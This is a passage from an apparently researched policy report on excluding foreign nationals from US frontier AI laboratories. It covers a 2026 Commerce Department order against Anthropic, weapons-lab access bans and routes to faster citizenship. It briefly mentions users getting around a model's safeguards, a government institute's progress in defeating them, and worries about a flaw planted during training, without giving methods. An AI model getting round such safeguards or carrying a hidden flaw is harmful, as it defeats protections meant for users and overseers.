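The law is less clear on whether the laboratory may consider her parents in China. Just Security suggests that laboratories adapt the government's clearance guidelines, including the one on foreign influence, for their most sensitive roles. The laboratory could ask everyone in those roles about close relatives abroad, but the policy would exclude far more immigrants than native-born Americans. Under Title VII, an employer may have to show that such a policy is job-related and necessary for the business. A laboratory could probably show this for the few people able to copy its weights, but it would be much harder to show for the whole research staff.

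## Barring non-citizens from frontier AI work

A private laboratory generally cannot reserve unclassified jobs for US citizens, but the federal government can order it to keep foreign staff away from a model. The Commerce Department imposed such an order on Anthropic for 18 days in June 2026. Officials had reportedly considered a similar rule for every American laboratory. A group of senators also wants to ban Chinese citizens from the government's own laboratories.

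### Whom a ban would cover

A ban on all non-citizens would extend the citizenship requirement for clearances to unclassified work. It would remove 325 people in the middle case for the 1,000-researcher laboratory. A ban on foreign persons, as export-control law defines them, would exempt green-card holders and refugees. A ban by country would usually cover citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The narrowest ban would let everyone keep their jobs but bar some people from particular assets, such as model weights.

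| Rule | Citizen born in Wuhan | Canadian with a green card | Chinese citizen on an O-1 | American back from Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No non-citizens | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| No foreign persons | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
| No citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Stays | Stays | Leaves | Stays |
| No non-citizens near the weights | Stays | Stays, without the weights | Stays, without the weights | Stays |

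A ban by country also needs a rule for people with two nationalities. Iran makes its citizenship hard to give up, so a Canadian researcher whose family fled Iran when she was six may still be an Iranian citizen. The drafters would have to decide whether to treat her as Canadian or Iranian.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026, Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic meant to offer only to invited organizations for cybersecurity work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, days after the launch, the company received a US government directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Executives had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to a New York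 Times report relayed by NDTV.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, by which it can notify a single company that it needs an export licence. Officials usually send these letters about particular buyers, such as those they suspect of links to weapons programs, and do not publish them. Just Security called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it barred foreign nationals everywhere from accessing models that had faced no export controls.

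Officials were worried that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had accused a foreign employee of wrongdoing. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had called the Treasury secretary to say Amazon researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had declined to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things.

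The order seems to have been based on nationality because export-control law was the tool the government had ready. A nationality rule is a poor remedy for a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could exploit the flaw as easily as a foreign one. The order also covered allies who were helping to find such flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards, and three days before the order one of its researchers had announced progress towards defeating them.

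Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its foreign staff could still use the company's other models. Public accounts do not cover what they worked on instead, whether their American colleagues kept internal access to the two models, or whether foreign researchers could keep training the next one. Managers reportedly changed their explanation more than once, and NDTV quotes an employee asking, "Does anyone know what to believe?"

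It is also unclear whether the order covered employees with green cards. Anthropic wrote of "foreign nationals", a term that often includes permanent residents. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the order as covering "foreign persons", a term that excludes permanent residents. If the order covered only foreign persons, the Canadian could lawfully have kept working with the models, but he could have done so in practice only if Anthropic had left them running inside the company.

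On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Under it, the company no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to approved organizations and their foreign employees, or to "Anthropic's foreign national employees", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that the exemption did not extend to Fable 5. For four days, foreign staff could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Officials who accepted this probably did not see the staff themselves as the main danger. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

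The order raised fears at other companies of a wider crackdown on foreign talent, according to The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. They were afraid partly because administration officials had previously floated barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models, an idea that industry opposition kept out of the president's June executive order, according to Just Security's summary of the report. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

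It is not publicly known how far the plan got or whether it covered permanent residents. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that if every laboratory faced the same restrictions, developing frontier models might become illegal because so many foreigners build them. That is an overstatement, since the government could grant licences and citizens could continue working. But each deemed-export application covers one person, so a laboratory might have to file well over a hundred before its teams could resume work.

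### The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic's staff

The Defense Department had already cited Anthropic's foreign workforce in a different dispute. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier lab to put models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products off military systems, and Anthropic sued in California and in Washington.

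On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in a declaration to the California court that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China. He argued that this increased the risk from adversaries because China's National Intelligence Law might oblige the Chinese employees to help Beijing. Michael reportedly accepted that rival laboratories also employed foreigners but had more confidence in their leaders.

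Three days later, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, responded in his own declaration that Anthropic staff had been through the government's clearance vetting. He said that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared personnel to build the models it intended for classified systems.

The two men were partly addressing different questions. Cleared citizens may well have built the classified version, but such a version normally starts from a general model that a much larger team trained. Clearing the last few dozen people to work on the model would not address a worry that someone planted a hidden flaw during that earlier training. But if Anthropic's rivals have similar workforces, its foreign staff cannot explain why the Pentagon singled it out.

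Neither court based its decision on Anthropic's workforce, so the argument about Chinese employees remains untested. On 27 August the California judge set aside one of the two designations, because the statute behind it requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic had only enforced its terms of use. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a law that covers manipulation by "any person". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains restrictions into it, whatever its motives. The company said it was considering further review, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

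### The ban at the weapons laboratories

The three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, already restrict entry by citizenship. Under the annual defence bill that Congress passed in December 2024, citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have needed a waiver since April 2025 to enter the non-public parts of these laboratories or the weapons factories. Without a waiver, the O-1 researcher could not, for example, join colleagues at Los Alamos to test a model on weapons questions, even if every question was unclassified.

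NASA went further on its own authority. In September 2025 it confirmed that it had restricted Chinese nationals' access to its buildings, materials and networks. Some of those affected were contractors and university researchers with valid visas.

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, and ten other Republican senators asked the Energy Department for a much wider ban. They urged it to stop granting Chinese nationals access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology", according to The Washington Times (2026). The department runs 17 national laboratories, most of which do civilian science. The senators' main concern was the Genesis Mission, a presidential program to speed up AI development that they compared to the Manhattan Project.

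The senators wrote that about 3,200 Chinese nationals had been approved for access, a figure The Tribune dates to the 2024 fiscal year. The Tribune also says these people "received clearance", which is misleading because a Chinese citizen cannot hold a security clearance. They had permission to enter a site or use its facilities. The figure leaves out Chinese citizens with green cards, and the senators thought there might be hundreds or thousands more of them. It also does not show how many people worked on AI or on anything sensitive.

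The Energy Department does not appear to have adopted the wider ban. Chinese spies obtained American warhead secrets from the laboratories in the 1990s, which gives some support for such a ban. But the best-known suspect of that period, Wen Ho Lee, was a naturalized citizen from Taiwan, so a ban on Chinese nationals would not have covered him. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They charged him with 59 other counts and dropped all but one, for mishandling defence information.

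The comparison with the Manhattan Project is awkward for both sides because a strict citizenship rule would have kept out both Enrico Fermi and the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, while the United States was at war with Italy. Fuchs arrived with the British team.

### The case for exclusion

Vetting looks for problems in a person's past, so it cannot detect pressure that has not yet begun. A Chinese researcher with an honest past may pass any investigation, and two years later the Chinese government may stop her father's pension to put pressure on her. A supporter of exclusion can therefore argue that the only safeguard is to keep people whom the Chinese government can easily reach away from anything it badly wants.

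Even a person's past is hard to check. The Chinese Communist Party has about 98 million members, and the senators argued that screeners cannot reliably identify them or their associates because China increasingly hides such ties. They also argued that thousands of applicants would overwhelm the department's counterintelligence staff. A frontier laboratory has far fewer Chinese employees to screen, but it has no intelligence service and cannot safely ask people in China about them.

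Barring non-citizens also prevents them from learning skills at a US laboratory that they could later use for a foreign competitor. A researcher who spends four years learning how a laboratory trains its models can return to China and do similar work for a competitor there without copying any files. Trade-secret law forbids her from taking specific secrets, but not from using the general skills she gained.

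Finally, one theft could be enough. Nobody can recall a copied set of weights, and the laboratory might never learn of the copy. Suppose that

benefit of exclusion = *S* × *p* × *D* × (1 − *q*)

where *S* is the number of spies avoided, *p* the chance that a spy succeeds, *D* the damage from a theft, and *q* the chance that the foreign state would have got the weights some other way, such as by hacking or by recruiting a citizen. With the invented spying rates used earlier, replacing 325 non-citizens with equally skilled citizens avoids about 0.3 spies in a decade. If half of all spies succeed, a theft does $100 billion of damage, and the state has no other way in, exclusion is worth $15 billion, or about $46 million for each person excluded. Even at frontier-laboratory salaries, that might be a good bargain.

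The benefit depends heavily on *q*, the chance that the state would get the weights anyway. If *q* were 80 percent, the benefit would fall to $3 billion, or about $9 million per person over the decade. A laboratory with poor computer security would therefore gain little by dismissing its foreign staff, and should probably fix its security first.

The benefit also depends on who is excluded. Suppose 100 of the 325 are Chinese citizens and account for 0.25 of the 0.3 expected spies. With *q* still at 80 percent, excluding them is worth about $2.5 million per person per year, compared with about $220,000 for the other 225, including the Canadian, which is less than most frontier researchers earn. On these assumptions, the argument supports a ban on Chinese citizens far better than a ban on all non-citizens.

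The argument for barring non-citizens from frontier AI work better supports a narrower ban on access to model weights, since most researchers do not need to be able to copy the weights. The narrower ban would not protect knowledge in people's heads, so how much a wider ban adds depends on whether the secrets most worth protecting are files or know-how.

Every version of the ban based on citizenship would fail to cover some of the people to whom the coercion argument applies most strongly. The researcher born in Wuhan is a US citizen, so she would keep her job under all four rules in the table, although the Chinese government can reach her parents as easily as it can reach her O-1 colleague's. A government that banned Chinese citizens because of the risk of coercion would have to explain why it trusted her, or start excluding Americans because of their relatives.

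### Chinese-born scientists during the China Initiative

The most obvious loss from a ban is the work that the excluded people would have done. A ban could also drive away people it does not cover. The best evidence for this comes from the Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022. It barred nobody from research but made many scientists feel like suspects.

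*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey between December 2021 and March 2022. Of the respondents, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Yet 89 percent of all respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

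Frightened people were probably more likely to answer the survey, and those who considered leaving may not have left. But in the same study, publication records show that the number of scientists of Chinese descent moving from American institutions to foreign ones rose by about 75 percent after the initiative began. The share who went to China grew from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021. Some of this would have happened anyway, because departures had been rising for years, China was spending heavily on its universities, and the last two years of data fall in the pandemic.

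*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enrol in an American doctoral program, and those who did enrol became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country after graduating. More of them chose other English-speaking countries instead. The paper also estimated that anti-Chinese sentiment lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent. The study period began two years before the China Initiative, so these results reflect the general worsening of US-China relations as much as the initiative's prosecutions.

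Suppose 300 of the laboratory's 1,000 researchers are of Chinese descent, most of them US citizens whom a ban would not exclude. If their productivity fell by 2 to 6 percent, the laboratory would lose as much output as if 6 to 18 of them had left. This loss would be much smaller than that of the 100 excluded colleagues, but would add to it. The 2 to 6 percent estimate may be a poor guide, because the study measured academic publications, and a company that pays well may keep researchers whom a university would lose.

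Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 top Chinese AI researchers were still at American institutions in 2025, and the period they studied covers most of the years of the initiative. Suspicion alone evidently did not drive most of this group out, but a ban on Chinese citizens would force out those who had not naturalized.

There is also some evidence that cutting ties hurts China. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) found that after the initiative began, researchers in China who had previously worked with Americans published lower-quality work on average. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found a sharp drop in how often Chinese scientists cited American work but no fall in the average productivity of researchers in China. Supporters of exclusion can fairly cite the first result, but both studies concern open academic science, and neither involves sending experienced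 people home.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen is the usual example of what can happen when experienced people go home. He was born in Hangzhou in 1911 and came to the United States as a student in 1935. At the California Institute of Technology he became one of the country's leading rocket scientists and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He worked on secret military projects during the Second World War although he was a Chinese citizen, and in 1945 the Army sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. He applied for US citizenship in 1949.

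In June 1950 the government withdrew Qian Xuesen's clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials seized his papers and locked him up for about two weeks. For the next five years the government formally sought to deport him while refusing to let him leave, partly in the hope that his knowledge would become outdated. It released him in 1955, around the time that China freed captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, a former under secretary of the Navy who had known Qian, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the Chinese missile program, which launched its first ballistic missile in 1960.

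Qian's case is strong evidence against excluding someone who already knows the secrets. By 1950 the United States could not take back what he had learned, so withdrawing his clearance deprived it of his future work without protecting his past work. The same would be true of a frontier researcher dismissed in 2026, except that her knowledge might become outdated in a year or two rather than five.

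Qian Xuesen's case is weaker evidence against refusing to hire foreigners in the first place. Someone who favours a strict rule could say that the mistake was giving a Chinese citizen secret work in 1942. But refusing him that work would have deprived the United States of one of its best rocket scientists during the war. It's also uncertain how much difference he made in China. The country had Soviet help until 1960 and other scientists trained abroad, and it would very likely have built missiles without him, though probably later. Nobody can know whether he would have stayed in California if officials had left him alone.

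According to Just Security, China is recruiting AI researchers through programs such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country. A laboratory that had to dismiss its Chinese staff would give these programs more candidates. A ban that applied only to new hires would avoid this problem, but it would take years to have much effect.

### Thefts prevented and capability lost

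Nobody has measured how many thefts an exclusion rule has prevented. Because spies are rare, a laboratory that had a ban and no thefts would offer little evidence that the ban worked. If there were one spy per 1,000 non-citizens in a decade, an invented rate, a laboratory that kept all 325 non-citizens would still have a 72 percent chance of having no spy among them. To detect the effect of a ban, someone would have to compare many laboratories over many years and find the spies who had never been caught.

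The capability that a frontier laboratory would lose should be easier to measure, but nobody has published an attempt. The June 2026 order might have served as a rough experiment if foreign staff had lost access to the models while citizens kept it, but it lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic has not released figures on its effects. The weapons laboratories have been under their ban since April 2025. A researcher could compare teams there that had relied on Chinese visitors with teams that had not, but no such study seems to exist. Even a good one would be weak evidence about model training, where a few people's unwritten knowledge may matter more than team size.

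### Action since October 2026

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk. They are therefore due around the start of February 2027. Foreign employees are not among the reported topics, which include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

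Its members could easily add them. Jay Clayton, who leads the force, is also Director of National Intelligence and so sets the government's clearance standards. One of his vice chairs, Emil Michael, signed the declaration about Anthropic's foreign staff, and another runs the federal personnel office. Clayton has said that Alfozan's alleged bugging of OpenAI "shows the lengths that people will go" to catch up with the United States (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*), but he did not call for companies to exclude foreigners.

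The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, partly to protect American AI from foreign states, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force is officially meant to deal with people who compromise the technology. This could lead to more prosecutions of insiders, but it sets no rule about who may work at a laboratory.

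As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any law that bars foreign citizens from private AI laboratories. A ban would not require a new law, because the Commerce Department still has the authority it used in June and could send another letter to any company.

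## Routes to faster citizenship

The government could clear more foreign-born researchers without changing the citizenship requirement by making them citizens sooner. To become a citizen, someone on a work visa must get a green card and then normally live in the United States for another five years. People born in China or India can wait longer for the green card than for the citizenship that follows. Congress has made exceptions for people who help national security, but the main one is limited to five people a year nationwide.

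### From work visa to citizenship

The period of residence required for citizenship starts when a person becomes a permanent resident, so the Chinese researcher's seven years on O-1 visas do not count towards it.

Most researchers get a green card through one of three employment categories. EB-1 is for people at the top of their field, EB-2 for those with advanced degrees or exceptional ability, and EB-3 for other professionals and skilled workers. An employer usually files the petition, but people of extraordinary ability can file their own. For most EB-2 and EB-3 jobs, the employer must first show that no qualified American is available.

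Section 1427 of title 8 of the U.S. Code then requires five years of continuous residence as a permanent resident, with at least half of that time spent in the country. The applicant must also show good moral character and attachment to the principles of the Constitution. The spouse of a US citizen can normally apply after three years. An absence of a year or more breaks the period of residence, so a laboratory that sends a green-card holder to its London office for that long could delay their citizenship by years. Some employees of American companies and research institutions can keep their period of residence unbroken if they get the government's agreement in time.

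An employer can pay for lawyers and write letters, but it has no formal role at this stage and cannot sponsor anyone for citizenship.

### The queue for green cards

The law provides at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and generally limits each country to 7 percent of the combined family and employment total, as Business Today's *EB 2 vs EB 3* (2026) explains. Workers' spouses and children use some of the employment-based cards. India has the same cap as Canada despite having far more applicants.

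The cap applies to a person's country of birth, which matters more than citizenship in only a few parts of the system. If the Chinese researcher had become a Canadian citizen before applying, she would still be in the queue for China, unless she could use the birthplace of a spouse born elsewhere.

Each applicant has a priority date, usually the day the first paperwork was filed. The State Department publishes cut-off dates every month, and only people with earlier priority dates can receive a green card. The table gives the November 2026 cut-offs from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026), with the time between each date and 1 December in brackets. None of these dates changed in December, according to Business Standard's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026).

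| Category | Most countries | Mainland China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | No queue | 1 August 2023 (3 years 4 months) | 1 February 2023 (3 years 10 months) |
| EB-2 | 1 April 2025 (1 year 8 months) | 1 October 2021 (5 years 2 months) | 1 November 2013 (13 years 1 month) |
| EB-3 | 15 June 2024 (2 years 5 months) | 22 January 2022 (4 years 10 months) | 22 January 2014 (12 years 10 months) |

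The times in brackets show roughly how long people now at the front have waited. Someone who joins today may wait much longer, because the cut-offs often advance by less than a year each year. If the pace stays the same, then

years a new applicant will wait = *G* / *r*

where *G* is the gap in months between today and the cut-off, and *r* is the number of months the cut-off moved in the past year. UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin* (2025) put the cut-off for Chinese applicants in EB-2 at 1 June 2021, so it moved only four months in the following year. The gap is now 62 months, which implies a wait of more than 15 years. The same calculation gives a little over 6 years for China in EB-1, about 4 years for India in EB-1 and 28 years for India in EB-2.

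These projections are rough, and the past year was unusual. According to Hindustan Times' *US visa bulletin December 2026* (2026), the State Department moved several dates forward because it was issuing fewer visas after the administration's national-security restrictions, and it warned that dates might move back. Green cards can also run out, as they did for Indian applicants in EB-2 in August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of State Releases August 2026 Visa Bulletin* (2026).

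### When the Canadian and the Chinese researcher could become citizens

Suppose a Canadian researcher got his green card in December 2019. He has been able to apply for citizenship since December 2024. If he applied now, he would need to pass an interview and a civics test and take the oath. This usually takes months, so he does not need a faster route. If he had got his green card in December 2023 instead, he would have to wait until late 2028 to apply.

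Some of a laboratory's permanent residents are probably in the first position, and persuading them to apply for citizenship would be the easiest way to increase the number of staff eligible for clearances. Some will not want to, because Chinese and Indian citizens who naturalize lose their original citizenship, which can make it harder to visit or care for parents.

The Chinese researcher would have to wait much longer. The standards for her O-1 visa resemble those for EB-1, so suppose the laboratory files an EB-1 petition for her on 1 December 2026. If the queue moves at last year's pace, she would get a green card in spring 2033, after more than six years, and could become a citizen five years later, in spring 2038. By then she would have lived in the United States for more than 18 years.

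If the laboratory had filed on 1 December 2023, she would be only four months behind the cut-off. She could expect the green card around summer 2027 and citizenship five years later. Filing early is therefore the most useful thing an employer can do. If the laboratory filed in EB-2 in December 2026, she would not become a citizen until about 2047.

A researcher born in Canada with the same record would face no queue in EB-1. She might get a green card within about a year of filing, and citizenship around 2032 or 2033.

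### The green-card memo of May 2026

Most green card applicants who work in the United States apply without leaving the country, a procedure called adjustment of status. On 22 May 2026 US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these applications, seemed to end it. In its announcement, *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Will Grant 'Adjustment of Status'* (2026), a spokesman said that temporary visitors must apply from their home countries "except in extraordinary circumstances".

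Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, asked whether AI researchers would now have to leave and wait in a backlog. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and co-founder of Coursera, called the change a "capricious attack" on legal immigration, according to NDTV (2026).

The memo behind the announcement, USCIS's *Adjustment of Status is a Matter of Discretion and Administrative Grace* (2026), was narrower. It instructed officers to weigh each case and to count an attempt to avoid the ordinary process abroad against the applicant. Under the memo, applying in the country is consistent with holding a "dual intent" visa, which allows a temporary worker to plan to stay permanently, but holding one is not enough on its own to win approval.

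This matters for the Chinese researcher because her visa, the O-1, is not clearly in that group. The Institute for Progress says the O-1 has "quasi-dual intent" and has asked the government to make its status unambiguous. If an officer sent her to China for an interview, she might be there for months, away from the laboratory and within easy reach of Chinese officials. A future clearance investigator would then have another period of her life that was hard to verify.

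The memo seems to have changed little so far. USCIS soon said that applicants who bring an economic benefit or serve the national interest would probably be able to "continue on their current path". More than a month later, lawyers had seen few changes in outcomes, although officers had begun to ask about the subject in interviews, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *USCIS Changes, And Changes Again, Its Approach To Adjustments Of Status* (2026). Frontier researchers are well placed to argue that they bring an economic benefit, but nobody has defined what counts as one.

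The memo's account of history is also open to dispute. Fishman wrote in *USCIS Upends the Status Quo for Adjustment of Status* (2026) that Congress created the procedure in 1952 so that eligible people would not have to go abroad. He wrote for the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours less immigration, so he had no obvious reason to side with the applicants. In October the American Association of University Professors and other groups sued over the memo and over a second policy, which lets officers refuse applications without asking for missing evidence. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS issues policy memorandum characterizing adjustment of status* (2026) listed no ruling by mid-November.

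### Suspensions by nationality

In December 2025 USCIS stopped deciding applications, including those for green cards and naturalization, from citizens of 19 countries under the president's travel restrictions. The next month it extended the hold to 39 countries. Iran was on both lists, while China, India and Canada were on neither. An Iranian researcher who met every condition for citizenship could therefore still have been unable to take the oath.

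Visas issued abroad are subject to separate limits. The Immigrant Legal Resource Center's *USCIS Policy Memo Targeting Green Card Applicants is Latest Tool* (2026) counted more than 100 countries whose citizens could not get them. The centre campaigns against these policies, and its count may combine several restrictions. Telling people from the affected countries to apply from home could amount to refusing them.

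### Five citizens and a hundred green cards

Subsection (f) of section 1427, which Congress added in 1985, is the exception that best fits a frontier researcher. It waives the five-year requirement for someone who has made "an extraordinary contribution" to US national security or intelligence activities. The head of US intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the immigration service must all agree. The applicant must have lived in the United States continuously for at least a year, and cannot be a persecutor, a serious criminal, a terrorist or a danger to national security.

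No more than five people can use this route in a fiscal year, and the intelligence chief must tell four congressional committees before each application. If one laboratory took every place, naturalizing the 325 non-citizens in the middle case would take 65 years.

The word "has" also means the contribution must come before citizenship. The Chinese researcher therefore cannot earn citizenship through classified work that only citizens may do. She would need to have done something remarkable without a clearance, perhaps discovering that a model could defeat the protections on military networks.

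Subsection (f) also appears to leave in place the rule that only permanent residents can naturalize. An older law, now 50 U.S.C. 3508, provides a way to get that status. Since 1949, the CIA has been able to have people admitted as permanent residents when its director, the attorney general and the head of immigration find that this would serve national security or the intelligence mission. The limit is 100 people a year, including family members. The law sets aside the usual grounds for refusing entry, and presumably the green card queue as well.

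Used together, the two provisions might in principle make the Chinese researcher a citizen within months. Subsection (f) does not explicitly require the year of residence to come after the green card, although a related law on the families of murdered intelligence sources does. She could therefore argue that her seven years on a visa are enough.

There appear to be no published figures on the use of either provision. Congress designed the CIA's power for defectors and agents. In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), a couple claimed that they had spied for the CIA while one of them was a foreign diplomat, and that the agency had resettled them in the United States, where they became citizens. They sued when the agency stopped supporting them. The Supreme Court held that nobody can sue to enforce a secret espionage agreement, so a researcher who received a private promise of help with citizenship might have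 no way to enforce it.

Section 1424 of the U.S. Code also generally bars former members of communist parties, including the Chinese Communist Party, from naturalizing for ten years after their membership ends, unless it was involuntary or met other narrow conditions. The section lets officials waive the bar for former members who have made "a contribution" to national security. The contribution need not be extraordinary, and the provision sets no annual cap, but applicants must still meet the ordinary five-year requirement.

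### Military service and private bills

Non-citizens who serve honourably in the armed forces can naturalize early. In peacetime they need a year of service and a green card. During a period of hostilities designated by the president, they do not have to serve a year first or meet the residence requirement, and those who enlisted in the United States do not need a green card. President George W. Bush designated such a period from 11 September 2001, and no president seems to have ended it. The government can revoke the citizenship if the person leaves under other than honourable conditions before completing five years of service.

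The US military normally accepts only citizens and permanent residents, so the Chinese researcher could not enlist without a special program such as MAVNI, which recruited non-citizens with scarce skills. The Canadian could enlist, but he already qualifies for citizenship without serving.

Congress can also pass a private bill for one named person, though such bills usually grant a green card rather than citizenship. They have become very rare. In 2011 and 2012 Congress passed only one, for Sopuruchi Chukwueke, a Nigerian who had come to the United States for surgery as a teenager and wanted to attend medical school in Ohio. A laboratory might get a bill for one exceptional scientist if a senator pushed hard for it, but it could not staff a project this way.

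Congress once cut the residence requirement for citizenship from five years to three for certain people of extraordinary ability who needed citizenship to represent the country at an international event. The law, dated 30 December 2005, also required officials to decide such cases within 30 days. It expired on 1 January 2006. In those two days Tanith Belbin, a Canadian-born ice dancer, became a citizen, and she won a silver medal for the United States at the Winter Olympics that February. A similar law for scientists would be easy to draft, but a security clearance requires much more trust than a place on the Olympic team.

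### Proposals for scientists

Nearly all the proposals for scientists would speed up the green card but keep the five-year wait for citizenship that follows it. The closest precedent, the Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992, did the same. It let up to 750 weapons and high-technology experts from the former Soviet Union become permanent residents without a job offer, partly to stop hostile states from hiring them. Congress later renewed the act and raised the limit to 950, and it lapsed in 2006.

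The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, made the most prominent recent proposal. Its final report in March 2021 recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to every graduate of an accredited American university with a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In February 2022 the House of Representatives passed a competition bill that would have exempted many holders of such doctorates from annual green card limits. The Senate did not accept the exemption, and the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law that August, left it out.

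The House also tried a smaller version in a defence bill in the early 2020s. The Pentagon would have helped select essential scientists and technical experts for green cards, up to 100 a year. That provision also failed in negotiations with the Senate. It would have suited a classified AI project better than the broader bill, because the government would have chosen people for the work it needed.

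In 2025, the Institute for Progress proposed steps that mostly do not need Congress. The government could add AI jobs to Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations whose employers can skip part of the paperwork. This would save time at the start, but it would not move anyone born in China up the queue. The institute also wants officials to "recapture" more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but nobody used, about two years' normal supply. Chinese and Indian applicants would gain much less from this if the per-country cap applied to those green cards. The institute's boldest proposal, "Project Paperclip 2.0", would have the Defense Department identify and recruit leading AI researchers abroad, including at Chinese laboratories.

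President Trump's Gold Card offers faster green card approval to people who pay a $15,000 fee and then $1 million. A laboratory could easily afford this for a star researcher, but Kraus points out that Chinese and Indian buyers may still wait for years because the country caps apply to them. The administration does not seem to prioritize faster naturalization for AI researchers. Kraus quotes White House adviser David Sacks as saying that "no one on the AI team will be working on immigration policy".

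### What a new citizen would still have to overcome

Citizenship removes the bar on applying for a clearance and the narrow limits of a Limited Access Authorization, but it does not change where the applicant's relatives live. The Chinese-born engineer who lost his case in July 2026 because of his parents had taken 16 years to go from a student visa to citizenship. Adjudicators would ask the same questions about the Chinese researcher's family even if she naturalized tomorrow.

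She would at least be able to bring her parents to the United States, because adult citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards and permanent residents cannot. The annual limits on green cards do not apply to citizens' parents.

A fast route also leaves an applicant's unverified years unverified, and he can end up applying for a clearance too soon. Suppose the government recruits a scientist from Beijing, gives him a green card on arrival and naturalizes him after one year. If investigators could confirm nothing about his life in China, four of the last five years would be unverified. Without witnesses to confirm those years, he would have to wait another three and a half years for the unverified period to fall below six months. By then he would be within six months of qualifying for citizenship in the ordinary way, so the fast route would have saved him very little time.

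The Chinese researcher already has seven years in the United States that investigators can check. Immediate citizenship would let her apply for a clearance more than eleven years sooner.

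## The MAVNI program and its security checks

The US government has already tried giving citizenship quickly to large numbers of non-citizens with scarce skills. Between 2009 and 2016, a program called Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) brought more than 10,000 of them into the armed forces, and many became citizens within months. They generally did well as soldiers. But the Defense Department kept adding security checks that it could not finish in time, and some enlistees waited years for a decision.

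### Who could enlist and how fast they became citizens

The armed forces normally take only citizens and permanent residents, but 10 U.S.C. 504(b) lets the secretary of defense admit other foreigners whose skills are vital to the national interest. The secretary used this power to authorize MAVNI in November 2008, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI)*. The U.S. Department of Defense's original fact sheet, *Military Accessions Vital to National Interest (MAVNI) Recruitment Pilot*, described a 12-month trial for up to 1,000 people.

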